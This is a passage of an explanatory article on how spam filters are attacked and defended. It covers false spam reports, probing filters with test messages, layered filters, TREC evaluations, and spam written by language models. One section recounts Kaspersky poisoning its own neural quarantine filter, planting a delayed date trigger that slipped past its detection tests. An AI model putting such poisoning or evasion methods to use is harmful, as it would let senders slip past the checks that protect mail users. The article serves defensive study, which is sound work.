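An attacker can also report wanted mail as spam. Under the simple scoring formula, a shop with 950 "not spam" votes and 50 "spam" votes scores 95. The attacker needs 188 false complaints to push the score below 80, where the shop loses automatic delivery, but more than 18,000 to push it below 5, where the filter would block all its mail.

Gmail's current rules for senders allow far fewer complaints. Besides the 0.3% limit on spam reports, Google tells senders to stay below 0.10%. A shop that sends 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users reaches 0.10% with 5 complaints. A competitor could push the shop to the 0.3% limit by joining its mailing list with 15 accounts, which would have cost about $1.50 at the 2014 price, and reporting every message. Google advises senders to confirm each new subscriber's address. That keeps a prankster from signing up strangers who then complain,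 but the competitor can confirm all 15 addresses.

Google may discount complaints from accounts that seem to be working together, though 15 accounts that otherwise behave like subscribers would be hard to spot. The evidence that people file false complaints against mail senders is indirect. Hearn feared that competitors would falsely report each other's mail if a filter couldn't check the reports, and said Google already saw similar abuse in AdWords, its advertising system. Bursztein found a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and described users of the message board 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017.

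Bursztein advises checking whether complaints are genuine and combining them with other evidence, and never letting them trigger a penalty directly. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval paid for it. Google had seen attackers add fake approval to innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. If a mail provider automatically penalised any sender that received false "not spam" votes, a shop's competitor could buy such votes for the shop's mail to get the shop penalised.

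### Checking a retrained filter

Some false votes will get past any limit. Bursztein recommends ensuring that no small group of users or IP addresses supplies a large part of the training data, and testing each retrained filter before it replaces the old one. In a *dark launch*, the provider runs both filters on the same live mail and compares their verdicts. The provider can also require the new filter to correctly classify a "golden dataset", Bursztein's term for a fixed set of carefully chosen messages.

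Testing on the fixed set would probably show whether the filter had become lenient toward pharmacy advertisements in general, but not whether one new domain had gained an undeserved good score, because the set contains no mail from that domain. RONI missed focused attacks for much the same reason. Comparing the old and new filters' verdicts on live mail could expose the domain, but some verdicts are supposed to change, so somebody has to work out which changes are mistakes.

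These tests also assume that the filter changes in distinct versions. Gmail's first reputation system recalculated its scores in batches, which took hours, and spammers tried to finish their campaigns before the new scores were ready. Google replaced it with a system that updates scores continuously. This gives spammers less time, but there is no natural point at which to stop and test the new scores.

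The security company Kaspersky tried to poison one of its own filters and found that such tests can miss an attack completely. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes the target, DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious messages while the rest of the anti-spam system updates its rules and rescans the messages. The network uses only technical headers: their order, the message ID and the name of the program that sent the message. Its training labels come from the verdicts of the whole anti-spam system, which also uses the message body.

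This arrangement lets an attacker choose the label without controlling any accounts. To disrupt a rival company's mail, for example, the attacker copies the style of the rival's headers, puts an obvious advertisement or a known phishing link in the body, and sends the result to Kaspersky's customers. The anti-spam system correctly marks these messages as spam, and the network learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

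The attack worked when the poisoned messages made up more than 5% of the training data. If the network trained on 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send over 5 million, and Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect them.

The researchers then made the attack far more efficient. Some mail programs write the time into the identification code, so the researchers put the date on which Kaspersky would release the new network into the poisoned messages' codes. The network learned to quarantine the rival's mail on that date, and the attack required poisoning only 0.1% of the training data, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million.

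Neither attack noticeably changed the network's precision or its recall (the share of spam it flagged). The poisoned messages were labeled "spam" in both the training and test data, so flagging them counted as correct. The rival's real mail would normally be too small a part of the total to affect the averages.

Kaspersky next compared the scores that the old and new networks gave to legitimate mail. Ordinary statistical tests didn't work, because large samples showed significant differences even between two networks trained on clean data, and small samples often contained none of the rival's messages. The researchers instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one set of scores has to move to match another. If one message in 200 moves from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest don't change, the distance is 0.8 / 200, or 0.004. They judged whether a distance was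 suspicious by comparing it with the distances between clean networks trained at different times. This test detected both kinds of attack.

This check failed when the researchers set the date in the poisoned messages a year ahead. Until that date, the network treats the rival's mail normally, so a dark launch finds nothing wrong either. A fixed test set is hard to rely on because mail changes and the set goes out of date. A real attacker would first have to learn which headers the network used and where its labels came from, both of which Kaspersky's own staff already knew. The company's only recommendations against the delayed attack were to search the training data for hidden triggers and to test how well the network resists them.

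## How large mail providers keep a filter hard to beat

Spammers can keep sending mail while a provider tests a retrained filter, so large providers need to act on evidence from new mail soon after it arrives. They also keep secret how the filter classifies mail, and they run several different kinds of filter on the same message.

### Learning before the campaign ends

Updating scores quickly protects against senders with no history. Hearn points out that a filter has to let through mail from unknown sources, because otherwise the provider can't find out whether people want it. A spammer with a new domain and new links can get mail through until the filter updates their scores.

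Suppose a spammer sends a million messages at 10,000 a minute. The whole campaign arrives if the filter takes four hours to lower the sender's score, but only 30,000 messages do if it takes three minutes. A spammer who can send 300,000 a minute still gets 900,000 through in that time, and Hearn thought spammers would outrun a filter that slow, so Google replaced its batch calculations with continuous ones. The new system ran in data centres around the world with no central machine, and it could keep working after losing several of those centres.

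*The War Against Spam*, a short 2007 account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes phishing campaigns against a bank's customers in which the source and content could change every hour. The filter had to adapt after seeing only a few examples.

Word to the Wise's *Gmail, machine learning, filters* describes a company that exploited the delay before filters caught up. The company's staff wrote test messages by hand until one reached the inbox, sent that text in bulk until the filters blocked it, and then went back to testing. The business was profitable until the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company almost a million dollars in 2006.

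A provider that identifies a malicious message after delivery can still remove it from the inbox. Microsoft (2026) reports that, for customers who also use another company's filter, its Defender filter accounts for 96% of the malicious mail removed after delivery. This figure covers only removed mail, so it doesn't measure how much malicious mail stayed in the inbox. Removal also doesn't help a recipient who has already paid or entered a password.

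Acting quickly is harder to defend when the filter is wrong. On February 5, 2026, a new Microsoft rule about links, meant to catch more sophisticated spam, began to quarantine legitimate mail. The incident ended more than seven days later, after the company had released the last messages, according to its service alert *EX1227432* (2026). Learned filters have made similar mistakes. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* describes a model that blocked mail with Adobe links for two days in April 2025 because the mail resembled spam. The day after that error ended, another model error began to affect mail from Gmail accounts. It was fixed in early May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

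Providers find out about missed spam faster than about blocked ham (legitimate mail). Recipients can report spam at once, but they rarely complain about a blocked message because they don't know somebody sent it. A filter that reacts to every new piece of evidence therefore tends to correct missed spam faster than blocked ham.

### What a spammer could learn from the spam folder

Secrecy protects against attackers who send test messages to find out what gets through, as the attackers in Lowd and Meek's work did. It can also mean giving up useful features, and Taylor and colleagues give a small example. Gmail could have sorted each user's spam folder by how spam-like the messages were, which would have grouped the doubtful ones and helped people find wrongly blocked mail. Google decided against it because spammers regularly tested whether their own messages arrived.

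If a spammer sends 200 versions of "Cheap pills, order today" to a Gmail account and the filter blocks them all, an ordinary spam folder would show the spammer only that every version failed. A folder sorted by spam score would also show which version came closest to getting through, and the spammer could start the next round from that one.

Google also declined to put its spam scores in message headers, where people who downloaded their mail into another program could have used them. Exact scores would help a spammer even more than sorting. If a filter adds up word weights, the difference between the scores of two messages that differ by one word is that word's weight. A spammer could measure 1,000 words with 1,001 test messages, while Lowd and Meek's most thorough search, which used only verdicts, took more than 60,000 to find the best few words. Many other filters wrote their verdicts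 into the headers. A former spam analyst explains in Microsoft's *Interview with Yahoo spam chief* that these headers showed analysts where to start when somebody forwarded them spam that the filter had missed.

Bursztein recommends giving senders as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, and never a detailed error code or a confidence value. He also recommends limiting how many tests one account or IP address can make, for instance by showing anyone who posts too often a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A side effect of such limits is that spammers buy more accounts and hijack more computers. Taylor and colleagues had already seen spammers pass CAPTCHAs on to other people, some of them paid workers and others who solved the puzzles to reach unrelated content without knowing whom they were helping.

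### Is obscurity a legitimate defence?

Hearn says spam filters rely heavily on "security through obscurity, because it works well". Cryptographers use the term as an insult. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy has a full description of it, as long as the key stays secret. Descriptions eventually leak, and an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole system.

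A spam filter has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. It has to classify mail from anyone, including attackers, and each verdict reveals a little about how it works. Kerckhoffs's followers are right that those workings can't stay secret for long. Good evidence for this is Lowd and Meek's attacker, who got spam through a filter after starting with no knowledge of its weights.

A filter's secrets don't have to last long, because retraining changes the weights and engineers can add new features without telling anyone. Hearn's argument is mainly about those features. Spammers know that filters check links and sending addresses, but they can't deliberately vary a detail they don't know the filter uses, and one such detail can be enough to expose a campaign. Hearn objected to moving the filter onto users' devices partly because spammers could then read the full list of features to vary.

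Secrecy is most useful for features that a spammer could easily change after learning about them. It helps less with a working link to the shop, because the spammer needs one even if he knows the filter checks links. A provider that follows both principles would hide what it can while ensuring that no single disclosure ruins the filter. One of Hearn's own projects comes close to this. To stop programs from opening Gmail accounts in bulk, he built a system that kept randomly generating new encrypted scripts to detect automated sign-ups. A spammer who decoded one script would still have had to deal with the next, much as if a key had been changed. Hearn says the system wiped out the sign-up programs.

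Secrecy is hardest to justify to honest senders, who can't check whether a filter treats them fairly. Bulk senders, including political groups, were asking Google about this when Kumaran (2022) wrote *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists the broad types of evidence that Gmail uses: the IP address, the domain, authentication and users' actions. It also says that Google was working to give senders more information through its Postmaster Tools website.

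Google stopped showing senders their reputation scores in Postmaster Tools, though its *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* promised new pages. Twilio's *Gmail to Retire Domain & IP Reputation in Postmaster Tools* gave the date as September 30, 2025. Plushcap's summary of that post, under the same title, says Google removed the scores because spammers might exploit them. This is plausible, since a spammer could have checked how far a domain's score had fallen before deciding whether to abandon the domain.

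Twilio's *Senders Gain Access to More Data with Yahoo ‘Insights’* describes a 2025 Yahoo service that shows senders their complaint rate and daily volume for up to 180 days. Senders can see from these figures that recipients are annoyed, but they learn much less about how the filter weighs the complaints.

### Passing several filters at once

Using several filters together protects against an attacker who has found the weakness of one. By 2007 Google was using handwritten rules, learned rules, clustering and sender reputation, which overlapped considerably. In 2018 Bursztein said Gmail's filter combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and "a few other secret techniques". A deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can learn how features affect one another.

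A change that fools one layer of the filter may not help the spammer with another, or may even hurt. A spammer can lower the linear classifier's total by adding good words, but that doesn't improve the sender's reputation. Moving to a new domain gets rid of a bad reputation, but also of any good one. When Karlberger and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, it had little effect on SpamAssassin because the filter also checked the links.

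Suppose three layers each miss 10% of spam, and the filter blocks a message if any layer objects. If the layers make unrelated mistakes, the share that gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one spam in a thousand. If the same messages fool all three, the share is still 10%, and the extra layers have achieved nothing. Meanwhile the false positives add up. If each layer wrongly blocks 0.1% of ham, together they may block as much as 0.3%.

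The calculation also assumes that no layer can deliver a message on its own. In the version of Gmail that Taylor described in 2006, mail from a domain with a very good reputation score skipped the statistical filter. A spammer who could send mail from such a domain only had to beat the reputation system, however good the rest of the filter was.

Microsoft measured how much an additional layer helps by comparing Defender alone with Defender plus another company's filter. *From transparency to action* reports that the extra filter increased the malicious mail caught by an average of 0.24% and the spam caught by 0.29%. The filters often flagged the same messages, according to the report. For February to April 2026, Microsoft put the gains at 0.13% and 0.28%. The extra filters helped much more with promotional mail, where the gain was about 17%.

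These gains are small either because the filters share blind spots or because Defender leaves little to catch. The figures cover only mail that at least one filter caught, so they don't show which explanation is right. Microsoft also has an interest in showing that its customers don't need other filters.

Gmail's spam filters make different kinds of judgement but depend on the same infrastructure, so they can fail together for reasons unrelated to spam. On January 24, 2026, a component that helped analyse incoming mail failed briefly. Other parts of the system kept repeating their requests, which overloaded the spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). Engineers had to turn off one kind of message analysis to let the rest recover. Gmail delivered unchecked messages with a warning banner and delayed some mail by up to ten minutes. Google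 says it delivered nothing erroneously, but GMX's *Google tackles Gmail issue with spam filter* (2026) relays reports that some spam appeared as ordinary mail.

### Mail that nobody reports

Layers can also share their training labels, and Taylor and colleagues explain why these labels are unreliable. Users label only the filter's mistakes, and many never label anything, so the filter has to learn what correctly delivered mail looks like from messages that nobody complained about. When a new kind of spam gets through, most copies may be among those messages.

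Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam reach the inbox and 50 recipients report it. A careless system would train on 50 copies as spam and 950 as ham. If the training data contains equal amounts of each, a word that appears only in this campaign gets a raw score of

50 / (50 + 950) = 0.05

so the filter learns to treat it as strong evidence of ham. The word counts against the message only if more than half of the recipients report it. Learning faster makes this worse, because the filter absorbs the wrong labels sooner. The spammer hasn't had to cast a single false vote.

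The spam folder has the opposite problem, because the filter may count a misfiled legitimate message as another example of spam if no user moves it out. Taylor and colleagues considered this worse, since so few people look in that folder. Sorting the folder might have helped, but the need for secrecy prevented it.

Google chose its training messages using several rules of thumb that the paper doesn't describe. The paper also recommends semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. For example, if users complain about 50 of 1,000 nearly identical messages, a filter can treat the other 950 as doubtful instead of legitimate.

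Newer systems can process far more reports. Wen (2024) says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a large language model Google trained on spam, phishing and malware reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced AI agents to grade the messages that customers submit. Both systems start from reported messages, so they don't by themselves solve the problem of messages that nobody reports.

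### Percentages that are hard to check

Google's published results show steady progress, but outsiders can't measure it. In *Spam does not bring us joy*, Kumaran (2019) reported that new models built with Google's machine-learning software, TensorFlow, were blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day. These included image-based messages, messages with hidden content, and small amounts of spam from new domains that also sent legitimate mail. Kumaran said Gmail was already blocking more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

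Those numbers are hard to reconcile with an earlier one. VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day* cites Google's earlier statement that it stopped 10 million bad emails a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. If that was 99.9% of the total, only about 14 million a day were getting through, yet the new models blocked another 100 million a day. Traffic may have grown enormously, or the figures may count different things.

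Google gave the same 99.9% blocking rate in 2022 and 2024, when Wen wrote that the language model alone blocked 20% more spam. The 20% can't be a share of all spam if the filter was already stopping nearly all of it. Wen also wrote that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, which is a more useful figure, though it still depends on people noticing the scams.

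### Was the spam war won?

In September 2014 Hearn wrote that, from Gmail's perspective, it was not implausible to say the spam war "has been won .... for now, at least". If winning means people see little spam, the evidence mostly supports him. Redmond Magazine's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025) reports that Microsoft, by its own figures, missed 0.003% of malicious mail and blocked 0.001% of clean mail. Word to the Wise, which advises legitimate bulk senders and sells no filter, agreed in its comments on the 2019 announcement that large providers blocked most of the worst spam. The remaining spam came in small, targeted batches that imitated ordinary marketing. Virus Bulletin's outside measurements from 2013 also supported Hearn, but only on hijacked accounts.

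But spammers haven't stopped sending. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counts about 7.6 billion email phishing threats between April and June 2026, or 84 million a day. If Microsoft missed 0.003% of them, about 2,500 a day would still arrive.

If a filter lets through one message in 1,000, a spammer who sends 100 million gets 100,000 through. Whether that is enough to be profitable depends on what the spammer is selling. These figures, like the others here, are invented.

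| | Pills | False invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who pay | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Profit from each | $20 | $20,000 |
| Income from the campaign | $200 | $20,000 |
| Income if the filter becomes ten times better | $20 | $2,000 |

If the campaign costs $500, the pill seller already loses money, but the fraudster still profits after the filter improves. A filter can therefore drive out advertising while fraud continues.

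Wen's examples from 2024 are of the more profitable kind. They include fake invoices that prompt the victim to call a phone number, and extortion messages that contain the victim's home address and sometimes a picture of the house. A phone number can replace the working link that Hearn considered the spammer's weak point. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with known motives to extortion or ransomware, though not all of those began with an email.

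Attackers are also using channels that a mail filter doesn't cover. By the end of June 2026, weekly attempts at malicious calls through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, were nearly ten times as high as in mid-2025. Some spammers similarly turned to hijacking Gmail accounts in 2010.

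## Testing filters on mail in the order it arrived

Outsiders can't check Gmail's percentages, but they can run several filters on the same recorded mail and compare their mistakes. The results depend heavily on whether the test keeps the mail in the order it arrived.

A common way to test a learned classifier is cross-validation. The tester shuffles the examples, divides them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. When the examples are emails, shuffling lets the filter train on some messages that arrived after the ones it is tested on.

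Suppose a stream of 2,000 messages includes 40 copies of "Cheap p1lls, order today", all in the second half. SpamBayes marks this message as "unsure" until it has trained on three copies, then marks it as spam. The table shows how many copies it catches in four tests.

| Test | Copies the filter has learned from when it judges a new one | Copies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | About 35 | 40 |
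| In order, each label given at once | 0, then 1, then 2, and so on | 37 |
| In order, each label 20 copies late | 0 for the first 21 copies | 17 |
| In order, training on the first half only | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled test also doesn't measure how quickly a filter learns. A filter that needed 30 examples would probably still catch all 40 copies after shuffling, but only 10 if the mail were tested in order and each message were labeled immediately.

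*Time-ordered evaluation* tests a filter on messages in the order they arrived and lets it learn only from earlier ones. Sahami and colleagues did a simple version in 1998, testing their filter on mail that arrived after the training mail. In the TREC Spam Track, which ran from 2005 to 2007, filters kept learning during the test.

### A mailbox made from Enron's

Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo in Canada organised the first track. Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, counts 53 filters from 17 organisations, tested on 318,482 messages. Every filter ran inside the same free software, which gave it one message at a time. The filter returned a verdict and a score, and the software gave it the correct label before the next message.

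The software blocked filters from using the internet so that anyone could repeat a test exactly. This ruled out live blocklists and other outside checks on the sender, which large providers already relied on. The track therefore mostly measured how well a filter could judge a message from the message itself.

Few people will let strangers read their mail, so Cormack and Lynam used messages from Enron, as they describe in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. US regulators investigating the company had released more than a million messages and files from 150 employees. About 43,000 were emails with more or less complete headers, but only about 5% of those were spam, so Cormack and Lynam added about 50,000 spams from 2005. They altered the headers so that Enron's server appeared to have received the spam in 2001 and 2002, and replaced the recipients' names with those of Enron employees.

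Wittel and Wu had left the headers out of their mixed collection, but Cormack and Lynam kept them. They instead ran two filters on the collection, searched the filters' word lists for anything that would identify the added spam, and removed the handful of clues they found, such as incorrect daylight saving times. The finished collection had 92,189 messages, of which 39,399 were ham and 52,790 were spam.

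Some differences must have remained, since spam from 2005 advertises the products of 2005. The organisers expected the public collection to produce odd results and checked it against three private mailboxes, whose owners ran the submitted filters themselves. The results on the public mail differed from those on the private mail no more than the private mailboxes differed from one another. (One SpamBayes entry took 22 days to get through a private mailbox of 49,000 messages.)

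### Settling the correct labels

Errors in the labels make a filter's test score less reliable. Cormack and Lynam started with a rough set of labels, ran a filter, and had a person recheck every message where the filter and the label disagreed. They corrected the labels and repeated the process with other filters.

Mr. X, the owner of one private mailbox, had used SpamAssassin for eight months and reported the mistakes he noticed. The resulting labels still listed 421 spam messages as ham, so a perfect filter tested against them would have appeared to block about 4.5% of the ham.

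The Enron mail was harder to label because the track defined spam partly by whether the sender had a current relationship with the recipient. Sports betting pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings looked like spam at first, but the organisers later relabelled many of them as ham. They built a tool to search other messages for evidence of a subscription. Even so, the method can't find a wrong label that matches every filter's classification.

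### What the scores measure

The track reported two error rates. The *ham misclassification rate* is the share of ham that the filter marks as spam, and the *spam misclassification rate* is the share of spam that it lets through. Cormack and Lynam refused to report accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, because optimizing for it leads to thresholds that make no sense for a mail filter.

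A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. The track summarised it by the *area above the ROC curve*, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen ham gets a higher score than a randomly chosen spam. An area of 0.019%, for example, means the filter scores the ham higher than the spam in about one of every 5,300 pairs.

The *logistic average* combines the two error rates at the filter's own threshold. It converts each rate to log odds, takes the mean, and converts the result back to a rate:

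logit(x) = log [x / (1 − x)]

average = logit⁻¹ [(logit(ham rate) + logit(spam rate)) / 2]

A filter that misclassifies 0.1% of ham and 10% of spam has error odds of 0.001001 and 0.1111. The square root of their product is 0.01055, which corresponds to an average error rate of 1.04%. A filter that misclassifies 1% of each has almost the same average, 1%.

The table shows how these filters would handle 1,000 hams and 1,000 spams, along with a third filter whose error rates are the reverse of the first one's. The last two columns give the total errors, counting each blocked ham as λ missed spams.

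| Ham blocked | Spam missed | Logistic average | Cost, λ = 10 | Cost, λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.04% | 110 | 1,099 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00% | 110 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.04% | 1,001 | 99,901 |

The first two filters are equally good if losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting through a spam, which is Graham's estimate. The third blocks a tenth of the user's legitimate mail, so hardly anyone would keep it, but its logistic average is the same as the first filter's. Cormack and Lynam say that the measure gives neither error more importance in advance. But under this measure, halving the odds of one error offsets doubling the odds of the other, and most email users would not consider that a fair trade.

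### The leading filters

These are some of the results on the 2005 public collection. The last column shows how much spam each filter would miss with its threshold set to block 0.1% of ham.

| Filter | Ham blocked | Spam missed | Logistic average | Area above ROC curve | Spam missed at 0.1% of ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (Bratko and colleagues) | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.47% | 0.019% | 1.78% |
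| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 0.30% | 0.048% | 3.41% |
| SpamAssassin, Bayesian part only | 0.25% | 1.29% | 0.57% | 0.059% | 2.56% |
| SpamBayes, best entry | 0.26% | 4.10% | 1.05% | 0.164% | 6.92% |
| SpamAssassin, as installed | 0.06% | 39.51% | 1.87% | 0.516% | 31.31% |

Bogofilter had the best logistic average, although it missed eleven times as much spam as the compression filter. It came ninth on the other two summary measures. The final column is probably the most useful to someone choosing a filter, because it compares all the filters at a level of lost mail that a user might accept.

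Bratko's compression filter had the smallest area on this collection and on all the mail combined. SpamAssassin did far better with only its Bayesian part than as installed, with its handwritten rules included. The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, because SpamAssassin had no internet access and couldn't check links against lists of known spam sites. Still, it is good evidence that a filter could learn quickly from a user's corrections, because the filters had no separate training set and their early mistakes made little difference to the totals.

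A different method led each year. In 2006, OSBF-Lua led. This filter by Fidelis Assis used pairs of nearby words and trained repeatedly on difficult messages. In 2007, logistic regression and support vector machines gave the best results, according to NIST, the US standards agency that hosts TREC. Both used short runs of characters instead of words.

A support vector machine gives each feature a weight, choosing the weights that leave the widest gap between the spam and the ham it trained on. Finding those weights takes longer as the training data grows, which had put off people who ran mail systems. Sculley and Wachman, in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, made the method fast enough by taking three shortcuts:

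- The filter adjusts its weights using only the most recent messages, between 500 and 5,000 of them.
- It retrains only after a message that it got wrong or classified with too little confidence.
- Each time it retrains, it makes a single pass through those messages instead of continuing until the weights settle.

With a window of 500 messages, the filter processed all 75,419 messages in the 2007 public collection in under four minutes, not counting the time to extract the features. A window of 5,000 took 51 minutes and reduced the area above the ROC curve only from 0.0099% to 0.0093%. The larger window helped much more on Mr. X's newer mail, where it reduced the area from 0.0166% to 0.0042%.

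The features were all the runs of four characters in the first 3,000 characters of a message. "Cheap pills, order today" contains 21 such runs, and changing "pills" to "p1lls" alters four of them. The filter can still use the other 17, although the four it loses are probably among the strongest evidence.

The track used Mr. X's mailbox every year, so the results on it give a rough idea of progress. The smallest area fell from 0.045% in 2005 to 0.036% in 2006 and 0.0042% in 2007. Meanwhile, the number of spam messages he received over a period of about eight months nearly quadrupled, from 40,048 to 153,893.

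By then the filters made so few errors that Sculley and Wachman doubted people would agree on the labels closely enough to measure further improvement. They had found a German stock tip in capital letters that was apparently spam but labeled "ham", and all their filters classified it as spam with high confidence. The 2007 collection had 25,220 hams, so one message labeled ham that scores higher than every spam adds 1/25,220, or 0.004%, to the area above the ROC curve. The filters' total areas were only about 0.01%, so a single doubtful label could account for a large part of the measured error.

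### Late and missing labels

These scores come from tests with *immediate feedback*, in which the filter learns the correct label as soon as it has classified a message. Real users don't label mail that promptly, so the later tracks added *delayed feedback*, in which labels arrive late or stop coming, and *partial feedback*, in which only some recipients supply them.

Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes the first version of the delay, which held labels back for an average of 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days' mail. Over the four mailboxes combined, OSBF-Lua's area rose from 0.030% to 0.191%. An entry from Tufts University, where Sculley and Wachman worked, went from 0.037% to 0.108%, so OSBF-Lua lost its lead over the Tufts filter when labels came late. Cormack saw little sign that filters had learned anything from the messages while waiting for their labels.

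In 2007 the filters got labels for the first 10,000 public messages and none afterwards. In the partial test they got labels for 30,388 messages addressed to a subset of users, but had to classify everyone's mail. In another test, each filter could request labels for 1,000 messages it selected. The table gives the area above the ROC curve for one of Sculley and Wachman's filters and for SpamProbe, an open-source filter they used for comparison.

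| Labels | Support vector machine | SpamProbe |
|---|---|---|
| All, immediately | 0.0103% | 0.0617% |
| First 10,000 messages only | 0.0225% | 0.1373% |
| Some users' mail only | 0.0858% | 0.4870% |
| 1,000 messages the filter chose | 0.0144% | not tested |

Partial feedback did the most damage, even though it supplied three times as many labels as the delayed test. The support vector machine's area was 0.019% on mail to the users who gave labels and 1.75%, about 90 times as large, on everyone else's. The overall figure stayed low, presumably because the other accounts, many of them disused, received little ham. A filter trained on one group's mail therefore worked poorly for other users. But training on everyone's mail did the first group no harm, which supports the administrators who ran one shared filter for a whole organisation.

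When the filter was trained only on labels for messages that scored close to its threshold, it did nearly as well with one label for every 75 messages as with all of them. When Sculley and Wachman gave it the first 1,000 labels instead, the area was 0.11%, and with 1,000 labels picked at random it was 2.95%. The random labels were spread over the whole stream, so the filter classified the early messages with almost no training.

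### An opponent who can't answer back

Cormack concluded in 2006 that the new mail was no harder to filter than the old and that "spammers have not defeated filters". This is reasonable evidence about spam in general, because spammers had spent the years in between adapting to the filters then in use, and the new mail includes whatever they came up with.

Testing on recorded mail is much less useful for predicting how a particular filter would fare once spammers started working against it, because the next message is the same whether or not the filter blocked the last one. Sculley and Wachman's filter lost nothing in the test by ignoring everything after the first 3,000 characters. If a large provider had adopted it, spammers could have put the advertisement after a long innocent passage. Jorgensen and colleagues had to add good words to spam themselves to find out how Bratko's filter coped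 with them, and Nelson and colleagues had to add their own poison to the 2005 collection.

The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) tried to make the test more realistic by using live mail. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes the plan for filters to compete for 24 hours that August on spam and ham as it arrived. The filters would get the full envelope information and simulated corrections from users throughout the day. This would allow a fair test of blocklists and sender reputation, which the TREC software had excluded. Spammers would still have little chance to adapt to the competing filters, since they would be writing their mail to get past filters already in use and would have only a day to notice the new ones.

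### Ham that never gets older

A recorded collection also becomes outdated, and its ham is especially hard to replace. Anyone can collect new spam by publishing an unused address and waiting. New ham has to come from people willing to share their mail, so researchers kept reusing the Enron emails.

*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda, 2018), a University of Oregon thesis supervised by Daniel Lowd of the good word experiments, shows the difficulty. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda trained filters on mail from one year and tested them on other years, which is a direct way to measure how fast a filter goes out of date. The spam came from an archive covering 2000 to 2016, but all of the ham came from Enron.

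The design can therefore show how spam changed, but not how well a filter would have separated it from the legitimate mail of the time. By 2015 the spam could mention products, companies and websites that didn't exist when Enron's employees wrote their emails. A filter trained on the old emails and the newer spam can learn that anything recent is a sign of spam, much as the early SpamBayes users' filters learned that anything dated 2001 was ham. It could score very well in the test and then block a real user's mail for mentioning a new phone.

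## Spam written by language models

In 2005 Lowd and Meek considered how a spammer could hide good words from a filter that looked for lists of unrelated words. The simple way was to search the internet for paragraphs that already contained many of them. A more sophisticated way, they wrote, would be to have a language model make sentences out of the words. A language model is a program that has learned from a large collection of text which words are likely to come next. Those available in 2005 could hardly have written a convincing letter. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, spammers have been able to have a model write the whole advertisement in good English for a fraction of a cent.

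Discussions of spam written by language models often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that spammers use these models, that the resulting text evades filters, and that it persuades people.

### How much spam is machine-written

The best figures come from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). University researchers and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimate that large language models (LLMs) were writing at least 51% of the spam by the end of that period. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

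Nobody can be certain who wrote a particular spam message. The researchers assumed that people wrote nearly all spam sent before ChatGPT came out, so they counted it as an error when a detector flagged one of those older messages as machine-written. They calibrated three detectors this way, tested them on emails they had generated themselves, and based the estimate on the most precise one.

The arithmetic behind such an estimate is simple. Suppose a detector flags a share q of all messages, wrongly flags a share f of the human-written ones, and catches a share t of the machine-written ones. Then

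machine-written share = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the detector flags 52% of all spam (q) and 1% of human-written spam (f), both invented figures. The machine-written share is then 51.5% if the detector catches all machine-written spam, and 65% if it catches only four-fifths. Machine-written messages that it misses can only raise the true share, so "at least" is fair as long as f is right. But f comes from 2022, and if human spammers have since adopted smoother templates or picked up the habits of machine prose, the detector now flags more of their messages by mistake and the estimate is too high. Such drift would be gradual, though, and the news site DIGIT describes a sudden jump in machine-written spam in March 2024, which a few large senders changing their tools would explain better.

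Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that machine-written spam was more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written spam, but was about as urgent. Some of the machine-written messages were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers try different versions of a message to see which works best. This motive is a guess, since the text of a message doesn't show what its sender measured. Rewording also defeats fingerprints of known spam, as random words did in 2004.

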